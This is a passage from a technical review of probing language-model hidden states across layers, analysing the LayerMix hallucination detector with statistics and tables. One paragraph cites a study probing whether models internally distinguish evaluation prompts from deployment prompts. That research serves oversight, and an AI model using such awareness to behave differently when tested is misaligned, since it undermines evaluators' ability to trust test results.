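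If $h^{(\ell+1)}$ is nearly a linear function of $h^{(\ell)}$, then almost any linear probe on layer $\ell+1$ can be closely matched by one on layer $\ell$. But the linearity score covers all the variance in the hidden states, while a probe reads only one direction. At a score of 0.99, the unexplained 1% of the variance equals that of about 41 average coordinates out of 4,096, which is ample room for a signal that layer $\ell+1$ has just added. In the toy model, layers 13 and 14 could have a linearity of 0.99 and still differ by 0.138 in AUROC.

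*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, layers in the second half make far smaller contributions than those in the first. Small late contributions would help keep a signal from earlier layers readable, as long as they don't point along the probe's direction.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason not to assume that features persist across layers just because the layers' hidden states are similar. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' hidden states, after subtracting each layer's average, was higher in larger models. The researchers also trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few learned features, on all layers together. For a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, although they had expected it to switch on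 at some layer and stay on. Their autoencoder keeps only the largest features in each vector (32 by default), so it can drop a feature whose direction is still present in the hidden state. A linear probe has no such cut-off and might still read that feature.

### Effective depth

Adding vectors makes layers look alike even if every layer writes something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out how much of the similarity comes from this alone. They compare layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when one layer's vectors are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Their measure of effective depth, after some rearranging, is

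$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(H_i, H_j)}$$

where $H_i$ holds the hidden states at layer $i$ for many texts. This is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. If no two layers had anything in common it would be $L$, and if all were identical it would be 1.

Suppose every layer's contribution has the same statistics and is unrelated to the others. The CKA between layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is then $i/j$, because the later vector contains everything in the earlier one. For layers 15 and 16, it is 15/16, or about 0.94. Putting the CKA of every pair of layers into the formula gives an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, which is always below 2. For 32 layers, it is 1.94.

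Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models with up to 27 billion parameters on 10,000 passages each. Fifteen were 20% to 44% below this reference, so their layers are even more alike than adding up unrelated contributions would make them. The main reason appears to be that the layers' contributions are correlated. Llama 3.1 8B is at about 1.47 for its 32 layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the model uses only one or two layers, since the reference is below 2 even when every layer adds something different.

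Untrained networks with random weights had an effective depth in the same low range, so high similarity between layers is not evidence that a particular learned property spreads over them. CKA also ignores rotations. If layer 20 held a rotated copy of layer 19, their CKA would be 1 and probes trained separately on each layer could do equally well, but the probe trained on layer 19 might fail completely at layer 20.

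*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computes the CKA of every pair of layers in 13 models and questions whether similarity is mainly local. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, CKA was above 0.8 for 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs (96%) and 125 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs (36%). Most of the similar pairs are therefore non-adjacent, but adjacent pairs are still much more likely to be similar. More surprisingly, layers 0 to 2 of this model form one group with layers 19 to 27, so layers with similar overall geometry need not be contiguous.

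### Layers that correct their neighbours

The toy model assumes that later layers don't change the signal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that layer $\ell+1$ often partly reverses what layer $\ell$ has just written. They computed the cosine between what each layer adds and what every other layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. The contributions of non-adjacent layers did not oppose each other on average.

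The pattern was missing early in training and developed during pretraining. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. The opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion, so a shared cause is unlikely to explain it.

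The next layer's correction varies by direction, so an average cosine of −0.2 doesn't mean that every signal loses a fifth of its strength. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer as a linear function and looked at the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was largest, which together account for a little over 15% of that contribution's variance. The next layer's responses clustered near −1, where it removes everything the earlier layer wrote in that direction, and near +0.5, where it adds half as much again. If a layer widened the gap by 0.6, the gap one layer later would be 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

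This predicts that a property should show a narrow spike in its layer curve if the next layer removes its direction, and a band if the next layer preserves or strengthens it. A signal that survives the next layer will probably persist, because later layers don't systematically counteract it. Patrawala and colleagues didn't train any probes, so these predictions still need testing.

The choice of token may matter too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token had an average of 12.4 corrections between adjacent layers (places where the cosine was below −0.1), compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Punctuation and numbers also had high counts, and the count rose for tokens later in a text. Prompts often end in a newline or a punctuation mark, so probes that read the last token may often be reading where corrections are most frequent. Averaging over many tokens could therefore give a smoother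 curve across layers, although nobody in these studies has checked.

### Same information or new information

Suppose probes on layers 16 and 17 both score 0.95. The layers may hold the same information, so the probes make the same mistakes (redundancy), or each layer may hold something the other lacks, so the probes fail on different examples (complementarity). A layer curve can't distinguish these cases because it reports only one score per layer. Averaging probes over a band, as Lee and colleagues do in LayerMix, can raise the score if the layers are complementary, but can only protect against a bad choice of layer if they are redundant.

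Accuracy curves hide even more when they are flat near 100%. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral themes at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. Every theme reached 100% accuracy at some layer, one did so at every layer, and the lowest score was 87.5%. The probes' directions still differed in ways that accuracy did not reveal. The test sets were also too small to rule out real differences in accuracy. They had only 8 to 16 examples per theme, and even a score of 16 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 79%.

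The residual update tends to make adjacent layers redundant. If later layers leave the earlier signal unchanged, a later probe can recover the earlier probe's score and also use any new information. The earlier layer adds information only if later layers cancel or obscure part of what was readable there. Averaging the two probes could still help when both layers hold the same information, because a probe trained on limited data may miss part of what its layer holds, and two probes may miss different parts. But the probes learn from the same examples, so much of what they miss is likely to be the same.

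### Applying one layer's probe at another layer

The simplest test is to train a probe at layer $i$, keep its weights and scaling fixed, and use it to score held-out examples from their hidden states at layer $j$. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a square table of AUROCs. AUROC suits this test better than accuracy because hidden states can shift by a constant from one layer to the next, which would make the probe's original cut-off useless.

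*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) ran a test of this kind on a different readout. The tuned lens is a learned linear map, plus a constant, that turns a middle layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Maps trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger when a map trained for a layer with a few unusually large coordinates was used at a layer without them than in the reverse case. Because the loss can depend on the direction of transfer, both halves of the table are worth filling in.

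If a probe trained at one layer also works well at another, its direction still carries the signal there. If it works poorly, the later layers may have removed the signal, or they may have moved the same information into another direction. In the second case, a retrained probe would find the information and make the same mistakes as before. A transfer test therefore shows whether a probe can be reused at another layer, but not whether probes trained separately at each layer complement each other.

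### Comparing the probes' errors

That requires knowing whether the probes fail on the same examples. A simple way to check is to correlate their held-out scores within each class and average the two correlations. A single correlation over all the examples would be misleading, because any two good probes give positive examples higher scores. If the classes are the same size, their mean scores differ by 2.4 and the noise variance is 1, two probes with unrelated noise would still have an overall correlation of 0.59.

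If two equally good probes have a noise variance of 1 and a within-class correlation of $r$, averaging their scores leaves the gap unchanged and reduces the variance to $(1+r)/2$. The AUROC of the average is then $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{1+r})$. With a gap of 2.4, each probe alone has an AUROC of 0.955, and the average has the following AUROCs.

| Within-class correlation | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
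| 1.0 | 0.955 |
| 0.9 | 0.959 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 0.0 | 0.992 |

Most of the possible gain from averaging is gone once the correlation reaches 0.9, and all of it can disappear when one probe is worse than the other. In the toy model, layer 20's score is layer 16's score plus extra noise, and the two have a within-class correlation of 0.91. Their average scores 0.951, slightly less than layer 16 alone. Layer 20 adds no information here even though the correlation is below 1, so the correlation should be read together with the held-out score of the average.

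Two classifiers can have similar error rates but make different errors. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) compared the classes that image models predicted directly with classes predicted by combining several probes. The overall error rates were similar, but through most of the network the two kinds of prediction showed little agreement on individual images. The paper also cautions that if a model can't tell two classes apart, both predictions may be guesses, which will disagree even though they depend on the same representation. Disagreement between weak probes, or on examples where both probes are very uncertain, is therefore poor evidence that the probes are complementary.

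### Comparing directions across layers

The remaining test measures the cosine similarity between the probes' weights. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran it for 17 concepts, such as deception, urgency and sarcasm, in 29 base models. For each concept he used about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. The direction at each layer is the difference between the two class averages, scaled to length 1. He also measured how far apart the classes were at each layer, relative to their spread, and divided the network into regions around the layers where this separation peaked.

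The direction turned a lot between the first and last layers of a region. The average cosine between them was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. To see how much of this was estimation error, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction twice at the same layer. In seven models the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97. He made that comparison at the peak layer, where estimates are most reliable, so the fair baseline for the first layer of a region is probably lower, though it is unlikely to be close to 0.285. The direction can also turn more across a wider region, so the average depends partly on where the method sets the region's boundaries.

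The direction turns more slowly after a region ends. The average cosine between the directions at a region's last layer and the next layer was 0.828, across the 598 cases where a next layer existed. The average was about 0.7 between adjacent layers inside the regions. The higher figure of 0.906 includes regions that end at the model's last layer, where the method compares a direction with itself. Henry checked only one step past each region, so a "settled" direction may still change before the output.

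The direction that separates the classes can turn across layers while the old signal remains. If the class difference at layer 10 is (1, 0) in two dimensions and later layers add (0, 3), the difference becomes (1, 3), whose cosine with the original is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The old probe, which uses only the first coordinate, still has a gap of 1 to work with. If the later layers had also cancelled the first coordinate, the cosine would be 0 and the old probe would perform at chance. Transfer can be good or poor when the cosine is low, so it makes sense to run the transfer test as well. A layer sweep may not reveal the turning, because it trains a new probe at every layer.

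Henry used ablation to test whether a settled direction makes a better probe, removing the direction from the hidden states and measuring how well the classes remained separated at the final layer. Removing the settled direction just past each region did more damage than removing the peak layer's direction in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). Against other layers at matched depth, it did more damage in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), about what chance would give. The advantage therefore seems to come from intervening later in the network, where fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept. Ablation also measures how much the final separation depends on a direction, not how accurately a probe reads it.

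Henry also removed several regions' directions at once in three models. This did more damage than removing the best single direction for none of the 26 concepts in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but for 13 of 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. The directions therefore seem redundant in the first two models and complementary in the third. As Henry acknowledges, removing an early direction changes the later hidden states, so the stored later direction may no longer fit them. Comparing the errors of probes on untouched hidden states avoids this problem.

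### Signals without a single band

The concepts in Henry had an average of 2.21 regions per model, and 380 of the 493 combinations had more than one. Two regions can be small peaks on one high plateau, so these counts don't show that most concepts have separate bands. Other studies find clearer cases of separate bands.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested every layer on MTEB, a collection of tasks for text embeddings. In every model, performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose towards the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top, while performance on reranking was nearly flat across layers. When there are two peaks, the five highest-scoring layers may come from both, in which case taking the best layer and its neighbours would miss the layers around the other peak. Layers that far apart are also more likely to complement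 each other than adjacent ones, though their errors would still have to be compared.

The curve of probe accuracy over layers can have different shapes for different properties, even with the same model and dataset. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for five targets in Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy at separating refusals from wrong answers rose until the last block, where the AUROC was 0.944, while accuracy at predicting whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle. For correctness on obscure questions alone, nearly every layer was within one standard deviation of the best, so the location of the peak is not meaningful. In the toy model, a curve that is still rising at the last block means that the layers widen the gap through the end of the network. There is then no plateau to average over, and including earlier layers could lower the score.

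The choice of readout can also hide a band. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary deployment prompts. In five of six models, probes on the last token performed best at early to middle depth. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 only in the earliest layers and were close to chance in the middle and late ones. Averaging over all tokens did separate the classes in the middle layers. The information was still present there, but the last token no longer carried it in a form the probe could use. When a sweep finds a signal only at one end of the network, it is easy to try a second readout before concluding that the other layers lack it.

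## Averaging probes over the best-scoring layers

When several adjacent layers score almost the same, picking one of them is partly arbitrary. In LayerMix, Lee and colleagues instead train a probe on each and average their outputs. The averaged probes score slightly above the oracle layer on average, but a single layer chosen with the same training labels may do almost as well.

### The LayerMix algorithm

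LayerMix has two settings: the number of layers to keep, $K = 5$, and the penalty, $C = 0.001$. It works as follows.

1. Run every training text through the model once and save the last token's hidden state at each layer.
2. At each layer, measure the AUROC of a penalised logistic regression by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
3. Rank the layers by their average AUROC over the folds and keep the top $K$.
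4. Fit a new probe at each of these layers on all the training data.
5. For a new text, average the probabilities that the $K$ probes give.

If $S$ is the set of layers kept and $f_\ell$ is the probe at layer $\ell$, the output for a text $x$ is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell \in S} f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

For example, if the five probes output probabilities of 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.58 that an answer is false, LayerMix outputs their mean, 0.674. Every layer has the same weight, so the averaging requires no training beyond fitting the probes.

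The first three steps are an ordinary layer sweep. With $K = 1$, LayerMix picks the layer with the best cross-validated score, so any gain from a larger $K$ comes from averaging.

Averaging probes over five layers takes little more computation and storage than using one. For a 32-layer model, it requires 165 regressions instead of 161. With 5,000 examples, Lee and colleagues report about 30 seconds on one GPU for the ranking and five seconds for the final probes. The detector stores five sets of weights instead of one, or about 20,500 numbers if the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

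### Models, data and the mean shift

The main experiment uses the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues test each model on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) and on two datasets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), which makes nine conditions. The models read supplied answers instead of writing their own. Each of five folds serves once as the test set, and the paper's setup section describes ranking the layers by five-fold cross-validation within the other four folds.

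Most of the paper is about the geometry of the signal, which Lee and colleagues describe as mainly a mean shift. The mean-difference direction, which runs between the two class averages, holds less than 3% of the variance but accounts for most of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.952 for penalised logistic regression. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts this direction for correlations between coordinates, reaches 0.920 and closes about 73% of the gap. A small neural network stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine conditions, so a linear probe seems to be enough here. The paper also reports that removing the mean-difference direction lowers the AUROC to 0.499, but this would happen on any dataset, because the best logistic regression weights are all zero once the two classes have the same average.

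With a simple probe at each layer, the main decision left is which layers to read. The best single layer depends on the model and, to a lesser extent, on the dataset:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a separate study of models stored at reduced numerical precision, found the same peak, near block 14, for one of these conditions, Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. That result comes from small neural-network probes, so the peak's location doesn't seem to depend on using a linear probe.

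For Qwen on TruthfulQA, LayerMix selects layers 17 to 21, each with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.93. The best layer is 18, so taking two layers on either side of it would have given layers 16 to 20 instead. Another passage in the paper uses layers 16 to 20 as its example for Qwen but doesn't name a dataset. The two passages may describe different datasets, or one may be a mistake.

### Results against simpler choices

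The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Layers read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerMix (top five by cross-validated AUROC) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Five layers chosen for diversity | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
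| Top five by Cohen's d | 0.926 | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Layer at three-quarters depth | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Layer at one-quarter depth | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

LayerMix gains 0.036 over the last layer and 0.013 over the middle layer. The last layer scores no better on average than a random one. How much the middle layer loses depends on where the peak is. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, the middle layer is the best one, so probing it loses nothing. In Qwen, the middle layer is 14 and the peak is at 18.

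Suppose a detector has to catch 90% of false answers. If the scores for true and false answers are normally distributed with the same spread, the middle layer, with an AUROC of 0.941, wrongly flags about 176 of every 1,000 true answers. The oracle layer (0.952) wrongly flags about 142, and LayerMix (0.954) about 135. LayerMix therefore gives about 23% fewer false alarms than the middle layer, a little more than the 15–20% reduction that Lee and colleagues report, but only about 5% fewer than the oracle layer.

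Averaging over all the layers does much worse than LayerMix on TruthfulQA (0.916 against 0.942), but it is close on HaluEval-Dialogue and slightly better on FaithDial. Almost all of the advantage of choosing layers therefore comes from TruthfulQA. The early and late layers are also weakest on that dataset, with 0.855 at one-quarter depth and 0.895 at the last layer, so they pull the average down more.

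The row for Cohen's d shows that a ranking can use labels and still be poor. Cohen's d is the gap between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes, measured along the mean-difference direction. The five layers with the highest values score 0.943, hardly better than the middle layer, which requires no ranking. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the ranking picking scattered layers instead of a band. Another likely reason is that Cohen's d ranks layers by how well they suit a mean-difference probe, while the final probes use logistic regression.

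Lee and colleagues tested some of these differences with a paired bootstrap of 1,000 samples and a Bonferroni correction for the nine conditions. LayerMix was significantly better than the last layer in all nine conditions, the middle layer in eight and the oracle layer in six. With thousands of examples per condition, a difference of 0.002 can easily be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. LayerMix also scored higher than cross-layer attention and concatenated hidden states, two other ways of combining layers.

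### Why averaging helps, and by how much

The earlier calculation for two averaged probes extends to any number. If each probe's noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two probes have a within-class correlation of $\rho$, the average of $K$ scores has noise variance

$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

This formula comes from summing the $K$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and the $K(K-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, then dividing by $K^2$. The variance falls to $\sigma^2/K$ if the probes' noise is uncorrelated and stays at $\sigma^2$ if it is identical. As $K$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, because adding layers can't remove noise that all the probes share.

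The same normal model as before converts this into an AUROC. It is a special case of the binormal model, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes for medical tests and which also allows the two classes to have different spreads. If every probe alone has AUROC $A$, then

$$\text{AUROC of the average} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{(1+(K-1)\rho)/K}}\right)$$

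$\Phi^{-1}(A)$ is about 1.665 for $A = 0.952$ and about 1.685 for $A = 0.954$. Raising $A$ from 0.952 to 0.954 therefore requires the variance to fall to (1.665/1.685)² ≈ 0.976 of its original value. With five layers, that means (1 + 4ρ)/5 = 0.976, so ρ is about 0.97. The table shows what other correlations would give.

| Correlation between probes, ρ | AUROC of five averaged probes |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.952 |
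| 0.97 | 0.954 |
| 0.9 | 0.959 |
| 0.8 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 0.984 |
| 0.0 | above 0.999 |

If the five layers held substantially different information, with a correlation of 0.5, LayerMix would have reached about 0.984. Its actual score suggests that the probes make nearly the same errors. At ρ = 0.97, averaging even an unlimited number of equally good layers would reach only about 0.9545. Lee and colleagues interpret the consistent gain as evidence of "systematic complementarity" between layers, but we would also expect a gain this small from nearly redundant layers.

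The value of 0.97 depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the five layers are equally good. If the best layer instead scores 0.952 and the other four score 0.945, averaging must first make up for a smaller average gap, so reaching 0.954 requires ρ of about 0.89. The selected layers differ somewhat, so the real correlation is probably below 0.97, but it is still high unless the other layers are much weaker.

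The estimate is also sensitive to rounding. A true gain of 0.001 would imply ρ of about 0.985, and a gain of 0.003 would imply about 0.955. Both AUROCs are averages over nine conditions, and the correlation may differ between conditions. Lee and colleagues' tests also reject normality for both classes' scores in all nine conditions, although the distributions are only mildly skewed.

Finally, the formula applies to averages of the probes' raw scores, $w \cdot h + b$, while LayerMix averages probabilities. The two can rank texts differently. Suppose two probes give one text raw scores of 4 and −1, and another text 1 and 1. The first text has the higher average raw score (1.5 versus 1), but the second has the higher average probability (about 0.73 versus 0.63), because a probability can't rise above 1 however high the raw score is. This should rarely matter when the probes mostly agree, as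 they seem to here.

In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh (1999) explain more generally why the gain from averaging is limited. They split a classifier's error rate into the Bayes error, which is the lowest rate possible with the given inputs, and the added error, which comes from a misplaced decision boundary. Averaging $N$ unbiased classifiers with uncorrelated errors divides the added error by $N$ but leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Correlated errors weaken the reduction by the same factor as in the variance formula.

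Suppose a probe misclassifies 10% of answers, and 8 points of this are Bayes error. Averaging five such probes with uncorrelated errors would reduce the other 2 points to 0.4, for a total of 8.4%. With a correlation of 0.97, it would reduce them only to 1.95, for a total of 9.95%. Because the layers give the probes different inputs, a combination could in principle get below the Bayes error of any one layer, but again only if the layers hold different information.

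Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the probes share. If every probe has learned to treat hesitant wording as a sign of a false answer, the average will do the same. Tumer and Ghosh also warn that simple averaging works best when the classifiers have comparable success and that one poor classifier can spoil the result. This fits the low score for averaging all layers on TruthfulQA.

### Choosing K

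Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of layers.

| K | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.952 |

The choice of K hardly matters in this range, since the means differ by at most 0.002. The score probably falls at K = 10 because ten layers are about a third of each network, and some of them are clearly worse than the best.

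Variance reduction alone doesn't explain why five layers beat three. With ρ = 0.97, three equally good layers should already score about 0.9537, which is most of the gain that five would give. But the measured mean for three is the same as for one. Rounding could hide part of a gain, and the remaining difference may be chance. K = 5 is also the best of the five settings on the same data that gives the headline result, so the 0.954 may be slightly too high, for the same reason that the best layer's score is.

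On FaithDial, the score falls from 0.957 with five layers to 0.955 with ten, but averaging all the layers gives 0.958. One explanation is that layers far from the peak are weaker but make more varied errors, so averaging enough of them compensates for their weakness. Five layers chosen for diversity scored only 0.953, so a few varied layers weren't enough.

Choosing K for a new task takes no extra training. The cross-validation in the ranking step already gives a held-out probability for every training text at every layer. We can average these probabilities over the best one, three, five and seven layers and compare the AUROCs. If K = 1 does about as well as the others, it is the simpler choice. To report a score, we would choose both the layers and K inside the inner folds of a nested cross-validation.

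### Adjacent layers are a result, not a requirement

LayerMix does not check whether the layers it selects are adjacent. It keeps the five highest-scoring layers, which form a block only if the layer curve has one broad peak. In the invented eight-layer sweep above, K = 3 would select layers 4, 5 and 6. Two peaks can split the selection, and noise in the scores can leave gaps in a band. Lee and colleagues write that the selected layers form a contiguous block in practice, and give Qwen's layers as the example.

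The variance formula doesn't favor adjacent layers either, since they usually make the most similar errors. The high scores of LayerMix's layers therefore explain its results better than their adjacency does. A direct test would compare the top five layers with the best run of five consecutive layers, but the ablation doesn't include such a run. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the two sets of layers would probably be the same.

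### How much comes from choosing the layers

Neither LayerMix nor choosing a single layer by cross-validation (K = 1) uses the test labels, so the relevant comparison is between these two methods.

The paper labels the K = 1 row of the K ablation "oracle", although the caption says that cross-validation chose the layers. If the row shows the layer with the best cross-validated score, choosing one layer with training labels was enough to match the oracle. Choosing a better layer would then account for 0.011 of LayerMix's 0.013 gain over the middle layer, and averaging for the other 0.002.

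If the row instead repeats the oracle's scores, the paper has no measurement of the single cross-validated layer, and we can't tell how the gain divides. The single layer would probably still score close to the oracle. Held-out selection lowered accuracy by at most 0.019 in Acharya and colleagues' work, and Lee and colleagues have at least five times as many examples, which should make the ranking more reliable.

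The oracle's score may be slightly inflated because it is the best of about 30 scores on the test data. On TruthfulQA, with roughly 2,000 examples per class and an AUROC of 0.94, the standard error is about 0.004. If ten layers were equally good and their estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula for selection optimism would give an inflation of 0.004 × 0.316 × 1.54, or about 0.002. This is an upper limit for those ten layers, but it is as large as LayerMix's average gain over the oracle, so the true benefit of averaging could be somewhat larger than 0.002.

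Averaging could also reduce the risk of picking a particularly poor layer, a benefit these results don't measure. The article *Ensemble learning* notes that combining models reduces this kind of risk, though the combination isn't guaranteed to beat its best member. The risk is low with thousands of labelled examples and a broad peak. With 100 examples, the cross-validated ranking would be much noisier, and averaging over five layers could help more.

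A different probe may also work better on small datasets. With 200 labelled examples or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first compressing the hidden states to three components chosen for their relation to the labels. With 500 or more, logistic regression on all coordinates was better.

### Results on 25 models

Lee and colleagues also ran LayerMix on 25 models (the three base models and 22 instruction-tuned ones) with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each model on three datasets, for a total of 75 conditions. LayerMix scored above the oracle layer in 64 conditions, level with it to three decimals in eight, and 0.001 below it in three. All three losses were on TruthfulQA.

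The average gain was about 0.0023, close to the 0.002 in the main experiment. It was larger on FaithDial (0.0036) than on TruthfulQA or HaluEval-Dialogue (0.0017 each). The six models with fewer than two billion parameters gained 0.0038 on average, and the other 19 gained 0.0019, partly because smaller models start from lower scores, where the same reduction in noise raises the AUROC by more. The largest gain was for Qwen3-1.7B on FaithDial, from 0.926 to 0.934. If the five layers were equally good, this gain would imply a correlation of about 0.90 between them.

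These results make it unlikely that the small gain in the main experiment was due to chance. But they are weaker evidence than 75 independent tests would be, because every model was tested on the same three datasets and many of the models are closely related. The tests also compare LayerMix only with the oracle layer, not with a single layer chosen by cross-validation.

### The paper's checks and limits

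Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over the oracle is only 0.002. They write that the main contribution is removing the need to find the best layer on held-out data. They argue that a separate held-out sweep would take as much computation and use up labelled examples that could have trained the probe. This is a good reason to rank layers by cross-validation, but it applies equally to K = 1.

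They also checked whether the gain could come from a better penalty rather than averaging. With $C = 0.001$ for both methods, LayerMix scored 0.960 on instruction-tuned models and the oracle layer scored 0.957, so the penalty doesn't explain the difference.

Lee and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with nested cross-validation, using five outer and three inner folds, to check whether selection had inflated the scores. The scores differed from those of standard five-fold cross-validation by at most 0.010 in every condition, and they call the bias negligible. A difference of 0.010 is small compared with LayerMix's gain of 0.036 over the last layer, but it is five times LayerMix's gain over the oracle and most of its gain over the middle layer, so the check doesn't settle those two comparisons. Reporting the difference between LayerMix and each alternative under nested cross-validation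 would be more informative.

The check also makes it less clear how the main scores were computed. The paper's setup section describes the ranking as nested inside the training folds, but the appendix contrasts the nested run with a "standard" one. If the main run was nested, the two runs differ mainly in the number of inner folds, and their agreement is little evidence about whether the main scores are inflated. If it wasn't, test labels may have influenced the main ranking.

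With random labels, the AUROC was 0.500 ± 0.003, so the procedure doesn't produce a signal from nothing. But this control can't detect every problem with the folds. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question in this dataset, and stratified folds balance the classes but may split a question's answers across folds. Any resulting error would affect both LayerMix and the single-layer probes, so it would distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

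Averaging several layers also doesn't change what the probes detect. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* studies probes meant to detect whether an answer fits the documents supplied with it. On a dataset of financial questions, a probe given only the answer accounted for 80.6% of the full probe's above-baseline signal. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial resemble the financial dataset more, because their replies can be false by contradicting information supplied with the conversation. Lee and colleagues rule out answer length as the main explanation, since removing its effect changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Running LayerMix on the replies alone would show whether other features of the wording distinguish the false ones.

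Lee and colleagues also list limits on where LayerMix applies. It needs the model's hidden states, so it cannot be used with models available only through an interface that returns text. They tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and their pilot on generated answers gives no reason to expect the same probes to work on such answers.

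## Other ways to combine layers

LayerMix trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the outputs afterwards. Most other methods train one classifier on several layers at once, so that it can learn how much each layer should count. For the linear methods, the score of a text is

$$s = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\cdot h^{(\ell)} + b$$

where $w_\ell$ holds the weights for layer $\ell$. Concatenation lets the classifier choose every $w_\ell$ freely. The learned layer mix uses the same direction at every layer and varies only its strength. Attention methods compute the strengths anew for each text. More freedom lets the classifier use more of what the layers hold, but it also makes overfitting easier.

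### Concatenating the layers

To probe concatenated layers, we put their hidden states end to end, standardise the coordinates and fit one penalised logistic regression. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and the 32 layers give 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 coordinates per text. With one weight per coordinate and a constant, the probe has 135,169 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a single-layer probe.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to solve a task. They had each model attempt every task without tools and labelled the task as needing one if the model failed. The probe reads the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 900 tasks, tested it on 2,250, and compared it with single-layer probes at two fixed depths. The table gives the AUROCs.

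| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

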